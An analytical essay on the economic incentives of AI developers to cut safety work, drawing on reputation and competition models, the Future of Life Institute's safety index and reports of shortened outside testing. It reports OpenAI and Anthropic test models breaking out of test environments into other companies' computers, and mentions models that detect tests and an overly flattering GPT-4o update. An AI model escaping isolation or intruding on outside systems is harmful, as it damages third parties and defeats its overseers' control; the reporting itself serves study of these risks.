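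Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that work on responsible AI is growing, with more safety benchmarks and more companies adopting policies, but not as fast as the use of AI. Similarly, a single company may spend more on safety each year while the number of people its mistakes could harm grows faster than that spending.

### Days instead of weeks

Testing time is a more informative input, because a shorter test saves money directly. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some outside evaluators were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limited how many requests they could send.

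Shortening a test can make it much less likely to find a failure. If a tester can run 150 sessions a day on the model from the earlier example, which does something dangerous in one of every thousand sessions, she has a 96 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once in three weeks of testing and a 53 percent chance in five days.

Cutting the testers' time meets more of the conditions than the headcounts do. The company releases its model sooner and keeps more of its computing power for other uses. The test becomes weaker, and any professional tester could explain why. The evaluators Axios describes relied on the companies' goodwill, so cutting their time breached no obligation. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with a company because it gives them access voluntarily. He attributes the short testing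 periods and limited access to that dependence. The European code's requirement of outside assessment should help, but it has the exceptions described earlier.

However, Axios does not say which companies shortened their tests, or by how much on average. Evaluators also have an interest in longer and better-funded work. Some of the pressure comes from technical problems rather than from saving money on safety. Larger tests need more computing power, models score so highly on older tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and some models can detect tests.

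Good tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test of hacking ability, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. That would have been much cheaper for the developer and would have shifted some of the risk to the software's owners.

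Companies can also save time by not repeating their own safety tests after changing a model. The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether the released version of their latest model was exactly the one that went through the final safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said it was. Google DeepMind said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that the model's summary documentation did not mention them. It added that it gives more detail in the full reports it writes for models it regards as new flagships. Nothing suggests that these changes did any harm, but the developer decides which changes are too small to require another round of tests.

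### Grades from outside reviewers

The most systematic attempt to compare developers is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly index. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the headings within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1. The companies did worst on preparation for catastrophic loss of control, where none got higher than a D+.

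The Future of Life Institute says openly that it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, because competition may reward profit over safety. It also advocates regulation, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers have serious worries about advanced AI. Some of the index's headings reflect these commitments, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and what position it takes on safety regulation. A company could disagree with the institute on both and still test its models thoroughly.

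The bigger difficulty is that the reviewers mostly see what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can hardly tell poor safety from poor disclosure, cannot verify companies' claims, and cannot assess how much they invest in protecting their model weights. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and those five ranked first through fifth. xAI had answered every earlier questionnaire but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but a company could probably also raise its grade by writing more down.

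Companies may also judge themselves by different standards. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. The reviewers nevertheless gave OpenAI's framework a slightly better grade. The questionnaire doesn't show whether OpenAI has further to go or is harder on itself.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly. It argued that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is itself a safeguard. This is a reasonable objection to grading every company on the same criteria, but it is less persuasive for controls that protect only people other than the customer, because customers have little reason to pay for them.

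The index is most useful for its specific findings. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which agrees with Olson's count of two or three people. They also found that xAI's evaluations included no data on whether its models could do AI research, and that xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that it assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, not after. These findings concern who makes decisions and when, which ownership determines in the theory, but they do not show that anyone used this discretion to save money.

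The grades do not meet the test's first condition, because a low grade measures the gap between a company's published practice and what the reviewers think adequate, and a company can fall short of that standard without having cut safety. A drop in a company's grade since the previous edition is better evidence, since the institute kept 35 of that edition's headings. But it also added two, on military use and serious incidents, which may account for some of the change. The reviewers had stronger evidence when they pointed out that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

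### A breach during a safety test

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios, the breach suggests that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during tests, before any customer has used the model.

Unlike the low grades and the short tests, this was actual harm to an outside party. It confirms that a developer can put others at risk before releasing anything. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that outside testing should begin while a model is still in training.

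Whether the breach was a case of shading depends on what OpenAI had decided beforehand. If a manager had rejected an engineer's proposal for a more strictly isolated network because it would delay the tests by two weeks, that would be shading, since the company would have avoided the delay and could have known the risk. If the engineers had built the most secure environment they knew how to build, and the models had found a way out that nobody had thought of, the breach would be an honest failure. Chan leans towards the second explanation, at least for the future. He told Axios that tighter isolation, earlier testing and monitoring all help, but that it is hard for people to build an environment that is secure against something much smarter than they are.

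The difficulty Chan describes can also count against a developer. If nobody knows how to build a secure box, a company that tests a model's hacking ability on a network with any route to the outside exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to. The company may be right to do so, because the test may prevent a worse accident later. But it makes that judgement alone, and it gains from finishing the test.

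The third condition is uncertain too. Breaking into another company's computers is normally illegal, but the law was written mostly for people, and a developer that did not intend the intrusion could dispute its responsibility. If a court held that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care and had failed to meet it, the breach would no longer count as shading in the strict sense, because the law would already have covered conduct that the contract did not.

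### Costs that companies have accepted

Developers clearly take some precautions that cost more than they earn, which they would not do if they bore none of the damage they might cause and cared only about profit. Before June 2026, Anthropic had a model called Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic did not offer the public a successor until June, when it released Fable 5 with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

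Anthropic had also given up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its AI model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In both cases, it accepted a loss before the harm it feared had become public. The simple version of the model, in which the internalised share k is zero, cannot explain such behaviour.

The actual explanation is harder to identify. The company's managers may care about the harm for its own sake. They may also expect that a disaster traced to their model would ruin the company, in which case k is well above zero for this type of harm. A catastrophic misuse of a named model would be highly visible, whereas thin testing usually is not, so the same company could hold back a dangerous model and still cut back on testing. Refusing a contract also differs from doing more alignment work, because it limits who may use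 the model and how, regardless of how thoroughly the company has tested it.

By contrast, OpenAI corrected one fault only after release. It told the institute that in 2025 it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after finding that the update made the model too flattering. The company could already return quickly to an earlier version, a precaution that itself costs money to maintain. Such a correction shows that a company responds to a fault once it has appeared, but is much weaker evidence of how hard it looked for faults before release.

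The timing matters because the owner in the 1997 model chooses his effort before anyone can observe the result. A company that regularly spends heavily after an accident and little before one may look very responsible, because its public record consists largely of its responses. An owner who bears part of the damage only when people notice it would spend this way.

### Other explanations for the same facts

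Much of what looks like neglect could be a sincere difference of opinion. Altman and Brockman may have believed that testing current models would do more for safety than research on hypothetical ones, in which case the company moved resources to what it thought was a better use. Some researchers agree that evidence from real systems is the better guide.

In principle, the pattern of a company's mistakes should show whether it is honestly misjudging risk or cutting safety to save money. A company that only misjudges risk will sometimes test too much or isolate a network more than it needs to, while one that is cutting safety will mostly make mistakes that save it money. Outsiders cannot use this test in practice because unnecessary precautions don't make the news, so almost all the mistakes they hear about are ones where the company did too little.

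Skilled researchers are also scarce, which may explain a small safety team. It explains the experience of OpenAI's team less well, because that team had its researchers but was short of chips. Chips were scarce too, but this does not rebut the charge of shading. The scarcer chips are, the more a company gains by taking them from safety research, so scarcity increases both the saving c(e) and the temptation to shade.

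A better defence is that safety work has diminishing returns. The first ten people who test a model will find most of the obvious faults, and the next hundred may find few more. If so, 3.4 percent of the staff could be enough, and a company that devoted 20 percent could be wasting money that would save more lives elsewhere. No one has measured how much an additional safety researcher achieves at these companies, so this defence may well hold for the largest teams. It is implausible for a company with two or three safety staff and no tests for a whole category of risk, and for evaluators who get five days instead of the several weeks they used to get.

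The last difficulty is that these companies, unlike Stockholm's private ambulance services, have no public counterpart, so nobody knows whether a public developer would have given its alignment team more chips or its evaluators more time. A public laboratory under pressure to keep up with a foreign rival might give them less. The private companies can only be compared with each other. Their scores on the index range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, and even given the index's faults, a gap that wide is hard to attribute entirely to paperwork. Private ownership by itself cannot explain the gap, because all nine companies are private developers.

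## Reputation as a check on cutting safety

Developers may differ in how much they cut safety partly because some have more to lose. A company that can charge more because customers trust it has a reason not to cut corners, even where no contract or law forbids it. Shleifer lists weak reputation as one of four conditions that make government ownership likely to be better, along with opportunities to cut costs in harmful ways, little need for innovation and weak competition. He notes that some private prison companies work hard to earn a good name because they want more government contracts, even though prisoners cannot choose where they go.

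### What customers pay for trust

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of repeat business is enough to make a company keep promises that nobody can enforce, such as one about the taste of a hamburger. They assume that customers tell each other at once about any company that cheats, and that it loses all its future sales of the high-quality product. Even so, every company in a perfectly competitive market would cheat, because competition pushes the price down to cost and leaves nothing extra to earn from those future sales. Customers who want high quality therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

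A simplified version of their argument gives a condition for honesty. Suppose that shading saves the company s a year, that customers detect it with probability q each year, and that detection ends a premium of π a year for good. Let r be the discount rate, which converts future money into its value today. At a rate of 10 percent, 110 next year is worth 100 now. A premium of π that starts next year and never ends is worth π/r today, because a deposit of π/r would earn exactly π a year in interest. If the company shades for one year, it gains s and runs a risk q of losing π/r. Shading does not pay if

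s ≤ qπ/r.

The same condition applies to a company that plans to shade until somebody catches it, since it faces the same choice every year.

If the premium π is 100 a year and r is 10 percent, the reputation is worth 1,000. When customers have a 50 percent chance of detecting a cut in quality, the company resists any saving up to 500 a year, five times the premium. When they have a 1 percent chance, it resists savings only up to 10. The same company may therefore be careful about the kinds of quality its customers can easily check and careless about the rest.

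Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium repays the seller for building up a reputation. An early draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), allows for customers who sometimes fail to notice the true quality. They must pay a premium equal to the saving from low quality, multiplied by r and divided by the chance that they notice. This is the inequality above in another form. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase.

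Reputation is also a weaker check when faults take longer to appear. In the draft's version with a time lag, which uses the same numbers, a seller whose faults always come to light after one year resists savings of up to 1,000 a year. If the faults take ten years to appear, the limit drops to about 63 a year, because the seller keeps the savings for a decade before losing anything.

Shapiro also found that a higher legal minimum for quality reduces the price premium needed to keep sellers honest, because a seller who cheats saves less if it still has to meet the minimum. Enforceable rules on AI testing could strengthen reputation in this way, but they would remove only the savings from skipping work that the rules cover.

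Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, so an AI developer whose managers do care about it may behave better than the inequality predicts. In the model, the most a company can lose is the value of its reputation, however much harm it does. If a disaster causes damage of 1 million and destroys a reputation worth 1,000, the lost reputation adds only 0.001 to k, the company's share of the damage.

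### Faults that customers notice

Customers do seem to react to the everyday quality of a model's work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second, according to prospectus figures reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The same figures imply growth of about 140 percent in the second quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. This is one commentator's reading, but it fits the model, in which q is close to 1 for a fault that customers meet every day.

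Customers learn less from experience about rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million sessions, a customer who has run 10,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of having seen it. Longer experience makes customers more confident without making them much better informed about this risk.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that trust rises with use. Among those who knew of Anthropic's assistant Claude but did not use it, 41 percent ranked it among their three most trusted, compared with 76 percent of its users. Zou cautions that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to choose it. If use does create the trust, Claude's reputation mostly reflects what people can learn by using it, which does not include how well Anthropic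 isolates its test networks.

Reputation also works best when a fault comes to light while the company can still correct it. OpenAI could withdraw its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but no developer can take back a weapon that its model has helped someone build, or recover every copy of stolen weights. Anthropic concedes part of the problem in its prospectus. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it may discover some capabilities only after it has deployed a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes another warning, that when AI helps build its successors, flaws passed on to later models could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

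### Tracing a failure to a company

Customers can punish a safety failure only if they know which developer was responsible. In the July breach they found out fairly quickly, though OpenAI's own monitoring contributed little to this. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, the models got out between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI reportedly did not know until Hugging Face publicly described the attack on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and one that feared embarrassment might not have disclosed it.

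Other failures would be harder to trace. A criminal who uses an AI model to plan an attack has no reason to name it, and he may have used several. Klein and Leffler note that when customers cannot tell whose product failed, every company in the industry loses future sales. If ten similar developers share the loss equally, the careless one bears a tenth of it.

The people harmed may also not be the company's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone whose likeness appears in a fake intimate image. If she has never used the company's product, her complaint affects its revenue only if its customers leave, either because they sympathise with her or because they fear that something similar will happen to them.

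A failed test often gives customers little reason to fear the product they buy, because the tested model is not quite the same. Days after OpenAI admitted its breach, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies' computers during tests. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic noted these models had run without the safeguards it adds before release. A customer could reasonably conclude that the episode was little evidence of how the released version would behave, even though test models might still break into other companies' computers.

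### When the premium may end anyway

A reputation is worth protecting only if the company expects to go on needing it. Klein and Leffler show that reputation fails to keep a company honest if everyone knows the last date on which it will sell. The company will cheat on that date because it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay the premium, so the company has no reason to be honest in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so customers never trust the company. If nobody knows the date, the premium can still keep the company honest.

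AI developers have no known closing date, but a company might expect to gain so large a lead that customers' opinions would hardly matter afterwards. For example, an AI system that greatly accelerated its developer's research could give that developer a lead its rivals could not close. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such self-improvement. A company that believes this may care more about the next two years than about its reputation in ten years.

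To include this possibility, let h be the chance each year that the premium ends for reasons unrelated to the company's own conduct. The condition becomes

s ≤ qπ(1 − h)/(r + h).

If h is 20 percent, a reputation's value falls from 1,000 to 267. Growth raises that value, because a company that expects many more customers has more future sales to lose. The table gives the largest yearly saving the company would still turn down when π is 100 and r is 10 percent.

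| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant premium | 500 | 10 |
| Premium grows by 5 percent a year | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 percent chance each year that the premium ends anyway | 133 | 2.7 |

Expectations about the future change the limits severalfold, but the chance of detection matters even more. If customers detect a fault only 1 percent of the time, even the fast-growing company will cut safety to save 21.

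A disaster at a rival can also end the premium. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not responsible. The reaction to the July breach suggests that other companies share this concern. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with openly available weights, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The companies thought the fallout might affect open models even though the models that broke into Hugging Face were not open.

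When one developer's carelessness damages the reputation of others, each has less incentive to be careful, because a careful developer may still lose its premium. The shared damage also gives developers a reason to watch each other, since each would gain if the others were more careful.

A company's owners may have shorter horizons than the company itself, because those who can sell their shares before a fault comes to light may not bear the loss. After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders and largest holders up to a year, with some exceptions.

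Anthropic's spending commitments partly offset this. Klein and Leffler argue that investments a company cannot recover serve as collateral, because it forfeits them if customers leave. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. It might resell some of that capacity, but losing customers en masse would still be ruinous. But as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains, these costs are largely fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. If revenue fell short, the company would need money quickly, and saving money this year would look more attractive than a good reputation later, which corresponds to a higher r in the formula.

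On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise gives the company more to lose if it visibly rushes out a dangerous model. It does little to deter inadequate testing, because outsiders cannot tell how much testing the company needed to be confident.

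### Whether buyers pay more for safety

Amodei has also argued that safety attracts customers, saying in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. This is plausible, because a business suffers directly when a model ignores its instructions. Large clients can also press for evidence of safety. Two of them provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, so the company could hardly ignore either one if it asked how thoroughly a model had been tested. But a client has more reason to ask about risks to itself than about risks to others.

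Ordinary users will pay for some protections too, at least in surveys. Zou asked each respondent to choose six times between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled their conversations. The choices implied that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was still the most common reason for a choice, at 38 percent.

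These answers concern imaginary plans. Zou, who works for the company Profound, treats the dollar amounts as relative values, not market prices. The experiment also made the decision unusually easy, because the plans stated exactly what each company would do. About 60 percent of the respondents did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. More than 80 percent said they worried about how companies used their data, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. If customers are this poorly informed about a risk to themselves, they probably know even less about what a company does to protect strangers.

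Claude is the most trusted assistant but not the most popular. Among respondents who ranked Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, 59 percent trusted Claude more, as did 66 percent of those who ranked Claude and Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini. Claude had the highest share of paying users, at 34 percent, just ahead of ChatGPT's 32 percent. Its users often write code with it and tend to have higher incomes, which could explain why they are willing to pay even if they pay nothing extra for trust.

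Trust may win customers without raising the price they will pay. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Among those willing to pay something, trust did not predict how much. A company that profits from each extra customer could still have a reason to be honest. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, and if customers do not distinguish between developers, a careful developer shares the benefit of its care with its competitors.

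### Customers and investors after the breaches

OpenAI's revenue appears to have risen sharply after July, but this is poor evidence that customers did not mind the breach. The Business Times put revenue at more than $40 billion a year in mid-August, and Axios reported a figure near $70 billion at the end of September. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may have measured revenue differently, which could explain some of the apparent 75 percent rise. OpenAI also began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Many customers may have wanted the new model despite the breach, and nobody knows how many others stayed away because of it.

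Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable because they come from a regulatory filing, but they have the same limitation. Revenue rose by 47 percent in the quarter when the company disclosed its own breaches, and it might have risen faster without them. Customers also had few obvious alternatives, since anyone who considered leaving OpenAI for Anthropic learned within days that Anthropic's models had done something similar.

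A mild reaction has some benefit for safety. If customers had deserted Anthropic after it disclosed its breaches, the next company to discover a breach would have had a strong reason to hide it. A company can protect its reputation by shading less or by making its shading harder to detect. In the earlier example, reducing the chance of detection from 50 percent to 1 percent lowers the expected cost of a year's shading from 500 to 10, so a dishonest company would pay up to 490 for the concealment. Reputation works better if customers punish concealment more severely than the fault.

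Anthropic's prospectus gave investors ample warning, devoting 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, so buyers may have paid little attention to the length of the list. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports strong demand. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

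Investors bought shares in the fast-growing company despite the breaches, but the listing cannot show whether the breaches lowered the price, or by how much. New shareholders who want more caution can do little except sell, because the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

Economists normally measure such effects with an event study, in which they estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, predict the return for the days around an announcement, and attribute the difference to the news. The method does not always give a clear answer. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018) reviews earlier work on cyberattacks, in which some studies detected a fall in the victims' share prices and another did not. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July 2026, so researchers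 cannot apply the method directly to their breaches. They will be able to apply it if Anthropic discloses another breach once its shares are listed.

Broader studies of the stock market suggest that investors pay more attention to AI's capabilities and to government policy than to accidents. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares that tend to rise with AI progress earn a larger extra return around the release of new models. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether shares sensitive to each type of news earned higher returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, worth about half a percent a month. The articles yielded no usable measure for safety failures.

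Shen's study ends before the breaches of 2026, and it might not have picked up their effect even if it had covered them, because investors who hold shares in many companies can spread the risk of one company's accident. They need no higher return for bearing that risk, though the company's share price may still fall. The result for misinformation is less strange given that the peaks in that category mostly came from policy news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen takes this to mean that investors want compensation for uncertainty about AI rules. If that is right, a serious accident might cost developers more through the regulation that follows than through lost customers.

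## Competition between developers

Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to a more careful one. Hart and colleagues leave competition between suppliers out of their main model, except for the extreme case in which informed customers spend their own money and choose among perfectly competitive suppliers. In that case, a supplier's price reflects both the damage from his cost cuts and the full value of his improvements, so he earns the whole surplus and chooses the first-best level of each.

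This is an argument for competition as well as for private ownership, and Hart and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A government can make public bodies compete with each other, and a private company can be a monopoly. A government that buys on the public's behalf can replace a bad supplier whether it is public or private, so this kind of competition does not clearly favour private ownership.

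### When buyers can discipline a developer

The first-best result requires buyers who can judge quality, who bear the loss when it falls, and who can switch developers. These conditions hold reasonably well for everyday faults in AI products, such as code that does not run. Switching is harder for a business that has built its software around one model, and a handful of frontier developers is not perfect competition, but developers still face real pressure to avoid such faults.

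None of the three conditions holds for catastrophic risk. Customers can hardly judge the risk, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Switching to a more careful developer does not protect customers either, because a disaster at one developer can also hurt its rivals' customers.

In the worked example, suppose customers reward the quality they can see and ignore the damage to everyone else. Competition then gives the private owner the full value of his improvements, and the product gets much better. At θ = 0.75, the surplus rises from 1 to 2, slightly more than the 1.86 under public ownership, but the damage stays at 6 because he has the same reason to cut costs as before. At θ = 1.25, the surplus is −2, compared with 1.75 under public ownership.

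Competition can also make the harm worse. Suppose that cutting safety work also lets a developer release earlier and take business from a rival, and that this business is worth half as much as the cost saved. The developer then sets 1.5c′ equal to 1, which raises its cost-cutting effort from 4 to 9. At θ = 0.75 it saves 12 and does damage of 9, so after subtracting the effort of 9, society loses 6 instead of 2. The captured business adds nothing to the total, because the rival loses whatever the developer gains.

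### One provider and several client firms

Competition works better where the harm falls on a company that can help prevent it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. More data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and each accident hurts the firm whose chatbot caused it, through damage to its reputation or a penalty.

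Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the client firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. The firm counts those customers as a gain, though the industry as a whole has gained nothing from the transfer. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in accident costs is worth

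(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to the firm as to the industry, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each firm that does its own training ends up with about 1.9 times as much effective data as would be best for the industry's profit.

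That does not make the chatbots safer than the public would want. When Tsoy adds consumers' gains from the products to the industry's profit, two competing firms never invest too much, and overinvestment requires at least three firms when γ is 0.8. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix adds it. More competitors can also reduce a firm's safety training in absolute terms, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lower costs per sale.

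The provider may invest too little. Its safety training benefits every client, but it captures only part of that benefit through fees it negotiates after paying for the training. The private owner in the 1997 model has the same problem with quality innovation. The provider gathers only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry if bargaining power is equal, the fee is a flat subscription, and the data is worth the square root of its quantity to the clients. As long as the clients do some training of their own, they make up any shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe but cost more to train. Safety suffers when the best amount of training by the provider would have left its clients nothing to add.

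Tsoy also considers several providers competing for the same clients. As long as switching has some cost, competition lowers the providers' fees without changing anyone's investment in safety. This result gives little reason to hope that rivalry between developers will make them more careful, though it comes from a brief extension of the model.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers frequent, smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The incentive to prevent these errors comes from accident costs that the client pays, so it does not extend to harm that falls entirely on third parties.

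### When weak rules lower safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to share the revenue, then the general developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product.

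In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies share the revenue equally. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the general developer can stop investing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the work. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to almost nothing, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

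A weaker rule can do more damage. With the same equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 gives the general developer a reason to stop investing, and final safety falls to that minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that leaves both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

They also show that rules on both companies can do much better. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without regulation, both companies would have liked this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

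Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not directly modelling bargaining or competition between clients. The treatment of the specialist's compliance costs seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the general developer receives an agreed share of revenue and can leave the specialist to pay for compliance. In Tsoy's, the provider and client bargain over what remains after the client has paid for its own safety work, so a provider that does less has to accept a lower fee. Under Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so the developer's effort raises the final level. A binding rule fixes that level and removes the developer's reward for the effort. Tsoy's clients add whatever safety is needed to reach a target, and the provider earns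 part of what it saves them both before and after regulation.

Whether a weak rule backfires in practice may therefore depend on how developers charge. A developer with a fixed revenue share could shift safety work to its clients, while one that renegotiates fees often would find this harder. Either way, a regulator who can check both the developer and the client has little reason to regulate only the client. But both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its standard perfectly, which nobody can yet do for the most serious risks of frontier AI.

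### How a close race can lower safety

Tsoy and Laufer and colleagues also leave out any gain a developer might get from being first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model around this gain in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works and does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

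Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.3, for an expected value of about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the follower, so it cuts its safety and overtakes. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.5. The follower would then have to go below 0.1 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than losing. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

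| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety, enmity 0.8 | Leader's safety, enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1 |

When enmity is high, reducing the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 87.5 percent. When enmity is low, the same reduction has no effect, because the follower would rather see a careful rival succeed than take the risk itself. A company that expects to lose most of its market to the winner has much the same incentive as one that hates its rival.

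More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows them, the risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. The same two teams would face a risk of 50 percent if neither knew any capabilities, including its own, because neither could tell that the race was close. The later *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which revealing capabilities instead reduces risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

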